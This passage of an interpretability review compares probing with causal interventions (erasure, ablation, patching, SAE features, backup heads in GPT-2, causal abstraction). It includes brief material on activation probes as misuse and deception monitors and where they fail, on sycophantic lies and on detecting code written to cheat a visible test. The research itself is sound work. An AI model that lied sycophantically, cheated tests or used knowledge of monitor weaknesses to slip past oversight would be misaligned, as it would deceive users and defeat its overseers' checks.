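The third row is the mixed policy from before, which follows the wall when the cues disagree. Erasing W changes its score to 0.4(C − 0.8W), which always points to the coin, so its accuracy improves. A rise in accuracy after an erasure therefore doesn't mean that the network ignored the feature.

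Two erasers that meet the same condition can affect the agent differently. Mean projection removes the direction (0.8, 1) from the pair (C, W), which leaves (C − 0.8W)/1.64 as the first activation and −0.8 times that as the second. The second activation then always has the opposite sign to C, so the wall-following agent would walk away from the coin on every level, and its accuracy would fall to 0 instead of 50 percent.

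Neither control in amnesic probing would reliably detect the mistake in the last row. If the network had hundreds of other activations, removing a random direction would do little harm. If the researcher gave the wall's direction back to the agent and retrained it, the agent could follow the wall and reach the coin 90 percent of the time. Most of the lost accuracy would return, which would seem to confirm that the wall was the missing information.

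This dilemma is general. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies it as a privacy problem, in which a hospital wants to share activations computed from X-rays without revealing a sensitive attribute of the patients. The paper proves that if a two-valued attribute is correlated with a two-valued task label, an eraser that removes the attribute across the whole population must either destroy all linearly readable information about the task, as in the network that represents only C, or leave the attribute readable by a linear probe among cases with the same task label. The pair (C − 0.8W, 0) is an example of the second outcome, because on levels with the coin on the right, its first number is 0.2 if the wall is on the right and 1.8 if the wall is on the left.

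The second outcome occurred in their experiments. After LEACE erased the presence of a chest tube from X-ray activations, probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues propose erasing only the differences that remain within each diagnosis. In the corridor, this method would not change a network that represents only C, because the network's activations don't vary with the wall once the coin's position is fixed. The method would therefore avoid the false conclusion in the last row of the table.

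A researcher could also check beforehand whether the two cues have separate representations, by testing the probe for W only on levels where the coin and the wall disagree. If the network represents only C, a probe that scored 90 percent overall will be wrong on all of these levels. For part of speech, the equivalent cases are words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, so the probe cannot succeed just by recognising the word. Elazar and colleagues accept that their probes may have relied on such correlated features, and they call what they removed an approximation of the abstract property.

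### Traces that survive, and earlier layers

Making a feature undetectable to linear probes doesn't erase it from the network. In the corridor, the one remaining number, C − 0.8W, still determines the wall's direction exactly. If its size is 0.2, the wall is on the side the number's sign indicates, and if its size is 1.8, the wall is on the other side. A linear probe with the usual training misses the direction because the common small values and the rare large ones cancel out in the average (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 1.8). But the later layers of a network are not linear, so they could use this information.

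BERT's later layers seem to recover erased information. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one layer, let BERT continue its computation, and trained new probes on the layers that followed. When the word was visible and they erased this information from any of the first seven layers, the new probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The later layers computed almost entirely from the edited activations, so these must have contained traces that the earlier probes could not detect. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can remove every such trace without destroying other information.

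The negative result on phrases shows only that BERT's output stage doesn't need information about where phrases start and end in linear form at the last layer. BERT may have used that information in earlier layers to compute something else that the output stage does need. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase ends did the most damage at layer 6. Erasing phrase starts did the most at layers 5 and 7, though the losses were small even there.

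The layer where erasing part of speech does the most damage depends on the erasure method and on whether the word is visible. With the word visible, Elazar and colleagues found the largest loss at layer 11 using INLP. Belrose and colleagues also found it at layer 11 using LEACE, but at layer 6 when they ran INLP themselves. With the word hidden, the layers around the third mattered as well as the last. Probing would not have singled out any layer, since part of speech could be decoded well at every layer when the word was visible.

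Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer in turn to keep later layers from recovering it, fitting each eraser to activations already changed by the previous erasures. They did this with seven language models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and measured how many bits the models needed to predict each byte of text, where fewer is better. Erasing part of speech raised the figure for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Predicting words from their overall frequency alone would need 2.90 bits.

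Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly represented parts of speech. The evidence for some reliance is good, because the random control had so little effect, but the size of the erasure's effect is harder to interpret. After the erasure, the largest Pythia model needed 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 that word frequencies alone would give on its test text. A model that had lost only grammatical information should still be able to use word frequencies, so some of the damage probably comes from activations unlike any that occurred in training.

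## Truth in a language model and object counts in a vision model

The erasure experiments on BERT tried to remove everything a linear probe could use to detect a feature. But a probe adds up many activations, and the network may use only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truthfulness probe into parts and tested which ones affected a model's answers.

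Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, was given factual statements and instructed to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". A probe that Bürger and colleagues devised in 2024 was used to score the statements along a single direction in the model's activations. At layer 20, given one true and one false statement, the probe scored the true one higher 98 percent of the time. Removing the whole direction flipped the model's answer on 18 percent of statements, so something along it affects the output.

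To divide the direction into parts, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For activations h, it gives

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is its strength on the current input. Most of these strengths are zero. Researchers call each direction an SAE feature, whether or not it matches a property people would recognise. They hope each feature responds to a single thing, whereas an ordinary activation usually responds to many. The SAE for this layer has 16,384 features.

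Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE features in two ways. The first ranking used each feature's alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction. The second used the model's sensitivity to each feature, which is how much the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False" would change if fᵢ changed slightly.

Of the top 100 SAE features in each ranking, only 12 appeared in both. The overlap was between 11 and 14 percent for lists of 16 to 200 features. Two random lists of 100 would share less than one feature on average, so the rankings are related, but only weakly. One likely reason is that the probe detects whether a statement is true, but the model was reporting something else, and its answers were factually correct only 40 percent of the time. Another is that neither ranking accounts for how active an SAE feature is, and a feature can align closely with the probe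 but hardly ever be active.

### Which parts of the probe affected the answer

The researchers ablated groups of SAE features by subtracting their contributions fᵢdᵢ from the activations. Ablating 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27 percent of the answers. Ablating 54 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating 54 chosen at random flipped 1 percent. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12 percent versus 8.5 percent, when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The share of flipped answers peaked at 31 percent with 96 shared features ablated and fell to 10 percent with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

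A flip means only that the score for "False" overtook the score for "True", or the reverse. This could also happen in a network too damaged to give either answer, so Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still replied with one of the two words. It always did, which rules out a breakdown but not a general push towards one answer. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Part of the imbalance arose because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements beforehand, but 12 percent of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4 percent of the "False" ones. The shared features may therefore represent a leaning towards the answer "True" as much as the truth of the statement.

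The most effective method of selecting SAE features took their activity into account. Each feature contributes its activation times its alignment with the probe, fᵢ(w·dᵢ), to the probe's score, so a moderately aligned feature can contribute more than a closely aligned one if it is much more active. Tiwari and colleagues trained a filter to find the few features whose contributions best reproduced the probe's score. Only 3 of the filter's top 16 features were among the 16 most closely aligned with the probe.

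| 16 SAE features chosen by | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and activity | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High rank on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Alignment only | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Model's sensitivity only | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Chance | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The selection in the first row used no information about how the model computes its answer, yet it flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction. The probe had picked out something the model uses, but the attempt to identify the important parts from the probe's weights alone failed.

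Those weights may not even be well defined. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a logistic-regression probe, a common kind of linear probe, with different penalties on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent, but only about 4 of its top 30 SAE features under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 with no penalty. They left this probe out of the main analysis because the features it "relies on" depended on an arbitrary choice of penalty.

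The method also requires the SAE to capture the information the probe uses. For a second probe, which detects code written to cheat a visible test, the SAE preserved only 26 percent of the probe's score, and ablating SAE features hardly affected the probe's classifications of the real activations.

### Counting objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared decodability and causal effect layer by layer in a vision transformer. This kind of network divides an image into square patches and computes a separate set of activations, called a token, for each. An additional token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network bases its answer on that token. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in images with 1 to 10 objects, until it made no mistakes.

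The basic experiment used one image with objects A and B and a second image with only A. The network answered 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The researchers then copied activations between the two runs, one layer at a time.

Copying B's token into the one-object run, which amounts to adding an object, changed the answer to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying A's token changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it in the opposite direction changed the answer from 2 to 1, even though both images contain A in the same place. By that stage, A's token must have carried some information about the rest of the image. Copying the CLS token changed the answer only in the final layers.

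Linear probes for the number of objects gave a very different picture.

| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Probe reads the count poorly, but patching changes the answer | Probe accuracy is above 90%, but patching has no effect |
| CLS | Probe accuracy reaches about 90%, but patching has no effect | Probe reads the count well, and patching changes the answer |

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, because each property occurs without the other. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers the network is still moving information from the object tokens to CLS, so it overwrites whatever a researcher has put in CLS. By the final layers this transfer is finished. An object token can affect the answer only while later layers still copy from it, so the count in the final object tokens is a clear case of information that the network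 has but doesn't use.

### A weak probe and an effective patch

The middle-layer result is harder to interpret. The network might use the count in a form that linear probes can't detect well. The probe was given one object token at a time, so it would miss a count spread over several tokens. It also had only 750 training images to learn weights for 768 activations, so a probe trained on more images might have done better.

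Research on truthfulness shows that a weak probe can be misleading. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, using true and false statements of five kinds. These probes were barely better than guessing at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They told a lie from an honest answer in about 55 percent of pairs, where guessing gives 50. But a linear probe trained on all the kinds of statement and lie together did well on every one, which shows that the first probes had missed a direction that worked for all of them.

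The patch may also have carried something other than the count. In the two-object experiment, "there are two objects" and "there is another object" both predict the answer 2, just as the coin and the wall are in the same direction in the corridor. The two statements predict different answers when an image has more objects. Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's token from a three-object image into an image with only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2, but never to 3. Copying the rectangle's token from a four-object image also gave 2, and adding the tokens of any two squares never gave 4.

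The token therefore seems to carry a partial signal that there are more objects. If so, the probe and patch results are consistent, because the two methods measure different things. The experiment still shows that a token can affect the answer when a probe decodes little from it, but it doesn't show that the network relies on a count it hardly represents.

A patch can mislead even more if it changes only one direction in the activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens. Suppose a network has two activations. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the feature, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0 on real inputs. A researcher patches the diagonal direction, which gives equal weight to both, from an input with activations (1, 0) into one with (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). Because the second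 activation is now nonzero, the output changes, even though neither activation affected the output on real inputs.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common this is in practice. Huang and Chang avoided this particular problem by copying whole tokens. But their patched runs still combined tokens from two images, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those on real inputs.

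### A good probe and no effect

If a probe reads a feature well but changing the activations along its direction does nothing, the probe may be at fault. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes for people's birth years to Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model. They chose this feature because earlier work had found a direction that changes the model's answers about it. They replaced the activation along each probe's direction with its value for a different person and checked whether the model's answer moved to that person's decade of birth.

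An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, but changing the activations along its direction brought the answers no closer to the right decade. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted them less well, yet using its direction roughly halved the error. (Emneby and colleagues measured the fit on the same people they had used to train the probes, which favours the first probe.)

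This follows from the formula for the weights. If the activations are expressed along uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is c/(s + k), where c is its covariance with the birth year, s is its variance and k is the penalty. Suppose a direction that the model uses has a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, while an unused direction has a covariance of 0.001 by chance and a variance of 0.0001. With no penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the unused direction. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.01.

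The result of an intervention also depends on where in the network it is made. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but ablating the directions for depth had almost no effect. Blocking the link through which a closing bracket gets information from its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Intervening on the calculation that selects the partner showed that the depth directions do take part in it, so the earlier results did not prove that depth is irrelevant.

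### Probes as monitors

Some companies use probes to watch for misuse of their models. Such a monitor can predict which requests or replies are harmful from information that the model itself does not use. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. With a threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless conversations in a calibration set, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for a separate language model that read the text.

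A feature's predictive accuracy can be more robust than its causal effect. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) used SAE features of GPT-2 small to detect which person the model would name as the recipient of an object. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still separated the cases perfectly, but ablating them had less than half as much effect as before.

A monitor does need to predict accurately on the inputs it will receive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested existing deception probes on honest replies that resembled deception, and the probes often flagged sarcasm and translations of deceptive lines. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Both problems concern what the probes detect, and testing them on more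 varied inputs would reveal these problems without ablation.

An operator who also wants to change the model's behaviour needs causal evidence, and the best direction for changing behaviour may not be the best one for detection. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best direction for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Ying and colleagues found something similar with their truth probes. Pushing the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction is still the better choice for a monitor, because it detects every kind of falsehood they tested.

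## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 and causes that ablation misses

A component can contribute to a network's answer even if removing it changes almost nothing. The best-documented case is how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model chooses the name. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56.

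The components they studied are attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. An attention head gives each earlier word a weight, called attention, and copies information from the heavily weighted words to the current position. It adds its output to a running total, which the model uses after the last layer to compute a score for every possible next word.

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do most of the task. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. The main copying heads, called name movers, are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). When the researchers passed a name's activations directly through a name mover, that name was among the five highest-scoring words over 95 percent of the time, compared with under 20 percent for an average head.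 Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are called negative name movers because they lower the score of whichever name they attend to.

### Ablating the name movers

The researchers then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about three unrelated people. This removes the identity of the name but keeps grammatical information. To their surprise, the right name's lead shrank by only 5 percent.

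When they repeated their search on the damaged model, they found other heads now supplying the name. They called the eight with the strongest effect backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four of these behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, one paid more attention to "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

A list of the heads that perform the task in the intact model would omit the backups. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness test, which requires a circuit and the full model to perform about equally well no matter which heads are removed from both. Their own circuit, which included the backups, passed the easier versions of this test. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the leads of the circuit and the full model differ by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original lead.

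"Interpretability in the Wild" suggests that the backup heads may have come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so could favor redundancy.

### Self-repair in other models

Dropout can't be the general explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a model trained without it. In *The Hydra Effect*, they gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, to a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind and ablated one whole layer at a time.

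The researchers compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's score. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers can respond. The total effect was often smaller. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often added more to the answer than before. The researchers called this the Hydra effect. Some late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

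McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with the formula y = x + f, where y is the output and x is a component normally equal to u. In erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. In self-repair, f is 0 when x equals u, and u when x is ablated to 0, so y is u either way. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both cases, in erasure because f was already cancelling x, and in self-repair because f replaces x's contribution.

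Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to individual heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found it in several families of models, mostly in later layers. On average, self-repair made up for only part of the head's direct effect, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

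Some of this repair happened without any other component taking over. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the running total by a number proportional to the total's size. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions get larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Another part of the repair came from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds x and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both and changes the total by only 0.3x.

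They also found that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated, so the heads are backups only for a certain kind of sentence. Rushing and Nanda leave open whether a head is irrelevant or important if it has a large direct effect but the rest of the model fully compensates for its ablation.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers of causation have long discussed this problem. Mueller gives the example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a glass bottle at the same time, when either rock alone would have shattered it. By Lewis's definition, neither throw caused the bottle to break, because it would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. In cases like this, called overdetermination, a researcher who removes one cause at a time will find neither.

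In preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Mueller argues that ablating single components will find the first cause but miss the backup, which shows up only after the researcher has removed the first. If the backup were perfect, ablation would miss the first cause too, since the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws. Researchers can find the first cause in a network because the backup seldom makes up for the whole loss, or because they measure direct effects. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring direct effects. They changed what each head sent to the output while keeping the other heads' outputs from changing in response.

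Mueller classes the backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Overdetermination would need several components to be active at the same time and have the same effect. For example, if a later neuron's activation is A₁ + A₂, capped at 1, and A₁ and A₂ are both 1, removing either one changes nothing. Without the cap, removing one would halve the activation, and an ordinary ablation would detect it.

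The usual reply is that contributions in neural networks mostly add up, as they do in the version without a ceiling. Mueller largely accepts this, and acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. *Representation in large language models* calls overdetermination "a ubiquitous feature of neural networks", but uses the word interchangeably with redundancy, even though many components can carry similar information and still each make a measurable difference.

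Additivity also depends on what the researcher measures. In the two-cue policy, the coin and the wall both added to the score, but setting either one to its average left every action unchanged. Mueller makes a related point about circuits. Researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which reduces a graded measurement to a yes or no. If networks store some kinds of features more redundantly than others, this procedure will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

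### Evidence since 2024

Patching in both directions can help find simultaneous causes. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's circuits, copying an "off" value into a normal run misses a cause when another is sufficient, but copying an "on" value into an "off" run reveals it. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of patch to sort the connections in language models. They classified a connection as part of an OR gate if only patching in the "on" value revealed it, as part of an AND gate if only patching in the "off" value did, and as additive if both did. The OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function.

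This is evidence of redundancy among active components, but the sorting depends on thresholds. If the thresholds for the two kinds of patch don't match, some additive connections end up in the OR group. Chen and colleagues introduced a score to check for such mismatches.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure redundancy on a scale instead. They take the output with everything on, subtract the output with only the component on and the output with only the rest on, and add the output with everything off. A negative result means the component and the rest of the network partly substitute for each other. For two rocks that could each break the bottle alone, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the bottle broke only when both rocks hit it, the result would be 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and if each rock did half the damage, it would be 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 =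 0.

In GPT-2 small, negative interactions of this kind lowered the backup heads' scores in ordinary patching. They can also have a large effect on how heads rank. On the same name task in the larger GPT-2 medium, the head rankings from the two directions of patching had a correlation of only 0.15.

The closest example of simultaneous redundancy comes from *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which examines a group of six neurons linked to the word "an" and vowels. Removing any one of the six barely changed the model's predictions, but removing several could disrupt them badly. In another group, linked to copying, removing a single neuron was enough to ruin the predictions. These tests kept almost no other neurons active in the relevant layers, so they don't establish how the six behave in the intact model.

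*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model with specially designed neurons. Ablating a single neuron that distinguished function words like "of" from content words made almost no difference, but removing the direction for that distinction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. However, many small additive contributions could produce much the same result without any backups.

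Researchers have found redundancy among components that are active at the same time, which Mueller had no clear examples of in 2024. It is still hard to document the strict case, in which several components are active in an intact large model and any one of them alone would produce the whole effect.

### Removing the primary heads first

Researchers can find a backup more easily if they already know what it backs up. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step method.

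1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the known primary heads, then ablate each candidate as well and measure the further change.
3. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the candidates by the difference.

A backup head should have a small effect in the first step and a large one in the second, whereas an irrelevant head has little effect in either. The subtraction removes the importance that a head already had in the intact model.

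Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly idle backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component. Their construction amounts to a score of q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if not, and b is the backup's activation. While the primary heads are present, the score is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup has no effect, just as with an irrelevant component, but once they are removed the score equals b.

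In a test of the method on GPT-2 small, ablating the three name mover heads lowered the correct name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29 on the test prompts. Ablating them together with the eight documented backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone.

The researchers measured how well each ranking recovers the eight backups by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the heads by their effects in the intact model gave 0.60, by their effects after the removal 0.76, and by the difference between the two 0.94. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method does not simply pick out heads that respond to any disturbance.

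The high AUC isn't fully independent evidence, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same three name movers. A measure closer to their original procedure scored higher, at 0.97. Gong and colleagues therefore also tested whether the backups produced the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the eight backups at their original outputs to keep them from responding to the removal, and the right name's lead fell by a further 0.57.

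For other groups of heads, the method's rankings agreed with this kind of freezing test better than chance in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires a starting set of primary heads, which the researcher has to supply.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the supposed backups respond to the primary component all the time. On their account, ablation reveals this response by changing the primary component's signal, and does not switch a backup on.

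In their main experiments, four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true. Each statement was paired with one that differed in one detail and had the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict.

Any change to a core neuron can be described as a dose. The dose is 1 at the neuron's normal activation, −1 at its activation on the partner statement, and 0 halfway between. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to the average, 2, is a dose of 0. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well past the value for the false statement. Two researchers who both say they "removed" the neuron may therefore have made very different changes.

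Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other units in later layers contributed to the verdict at each dose. They did this by replacing a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement and recording how far the correct verdict's lead fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + gain × dose

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict, and "gain" is how much the unit's contribution changes with the core's signal. When that signal is stronger, a unit with positive gain (a relay) contributes more, and a unit with negative gain (a counterweight) contributes less.

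For one neuron in the Mistral model, own and gain are both about −0.4 on true statements. In the intact model it contributes −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8, so it works against the correct verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes −0.4. Ablating the core would therefore show the neuron offsetting 0.4 of the loss, even though it still pushes towards the wrong answer.

Of the 81 units the researchers tested, 68 followed the law, meaning that their gain was reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Those proportions may not hold for other units, because the researchers chose units linked to words about truth and falsity. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at the doses halfway between, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted the responses at those halfway doses better, so the straight line is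 an approximation. The line fails beyond −1, where the responses level off.

The researchers repeated the test on GPT-2 small, changing the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9. This change can reach the ten heads of the published circuit that lie in later layers. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative gains: five backup heads, the negative name mover 10.7 and, unexpectedly, 10.0, one of the three original name movers.

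The gain of head 10.7 was −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13. Lowering the dose from 1 to 0 would therefore raise the contribution of 10.7 by 0.89 and the contributions of the five backups by 0.31 in total. By this measure, most of the compensation came from head 10.7 suppressing the right name less rather than from other heads starting to supply it. The evidence from individual heads is less secure, because two of the seven fail the test when the fit leaves out the intact model.

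### Whether the redundancy is real

The dose law is evidence against the idea that backup heads stay inactive until damage to the network triggers them. The responses have no visible threshold, and doses between −1 and 1 correspond to activations in the core's normal range. This fits Rushing and Nanda's observation that the backup heads also move names on ordinary text.

But we would also expect a negative gain from a backup. Three constructed units illustrate this, and the last has the Mistral neuron's values.

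| Unit | Own | Gain | Contribution in the intact model (dose 1) | Contribution without the core's signal (dose 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle backup | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Partly active backup | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Suppressor | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

All three are counterweights. If conditional co-ablation measured the same contributions, its score would be the contribution at dose 0 minus the contribution at dose 1, or own − (own + gain) = −gain. Gong and colleagues' figures differ because they measure changes in the scores of all possible words. The two methods still test for nearly the same property, which one paper describes as a backup that becomes important and the other as a constant coupling.

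Whether a unit is evidence of redundancy depends on the sign of its own contribution. A unit with a positive contribution supports the right answer when the core's signal is gone, so the network has a spare source for that answer, whereas a unit with a negative contribution only interferes less. The freezing test doesn't distinguish these cases, because holding either kind of unit at its original strength would lower the right name's lead.

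The evidence suggests that GPT-2's backup heads are a real spare source. Gong and colleagues found that the eight heads supported the right name, "Mary", both before and after the three name movers were removed, directly adding 0.57 to its lead in the intact model and 1.68 after the removal. Calling such heads "counterweights" is misleading if it suggests that they oppose the right answer, though the name suits head 10.7. The dose law therefore explains part of what researchers had called self-repair without redundancy, and gives a different description of the redundancy in the rest.

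The idle backup in the table is a case of preemption. The partly active one falls between Mueller's two categories, preemption and two equal causes, because it contributes alongside the core and contributes more when the core is removed.

It is still clear that GPT-2 relies on which name is repeated, whichever heads deliver the answer. The name movers and their backups can carry the same name, so changing the sentence tests them all together. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent.

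## Small networks that fit many causal explanations

Ablation and patching can show that part of a network affects its output. Researchers often also want to know what steps the network goes through to reach its answer, and they can test claims about these steps by intervening too. Several incompatible claims about the same network can all correctly predict the result of every intervention, even though such success seems to support a claim strongly.

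### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. A researcher writes down the algorithm, including its intermediate variables, and proposes a map between those variables and parts of the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on its variables gives the same results as making the corresponding interventions on the network.

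A common test case is the hierarchical equality task. A network receives four items and should answer "yes" if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. One algorithm computes whether the first two items are equal (L) and whether the last two are equal (R), then answers "yes" if L and R have the same value.

Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations carry L. On one input the items in each pair are equal, so L and R are true and the answer is "yes". On a second input the first two items differ, so L is false. Copying that value into the algorithm's run on the first input changes the answer to "no", because R is still true. The researcher copies those activations from the network's run on the second input into its run on the first and checks whether the network also switches to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests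 in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers need a way to find it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the map by repeating these steps:

1. Transform a layer's activations into new coordinates with an invertible function, and reserve some of the coordinates for each variable.
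2. Replace one variable's coordinates with their values on another input, and transform back to ordinary activations.
3. Let the network finish its computation, and compare its answer with the algorithm's.
4. Adjust the function to make the two agree more often, without changing the network's own parameters.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes this method as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. In the original method, the transformation is a rotation, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn how many coordinates each variable needs.

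The original work found a perfect alignment for a variable that recorded whether one word's meaning implies another's. Closer inspection showed that the activations for this variable could be split into representations of the words themselves. The activations could therefore be described as representing either the relation between the words or the words' identities.

### Counting every explanation

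In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They called two explanations incompatible if they proposed different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

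Their first search began with circuits. They tested every possible subnetwork by deleting everything outside it, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or 45,543 altogether.

In the second search, the researchers started with two algorithms for computing XOR and tried assigning their intermediate variables to every possible set of neurons. They found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

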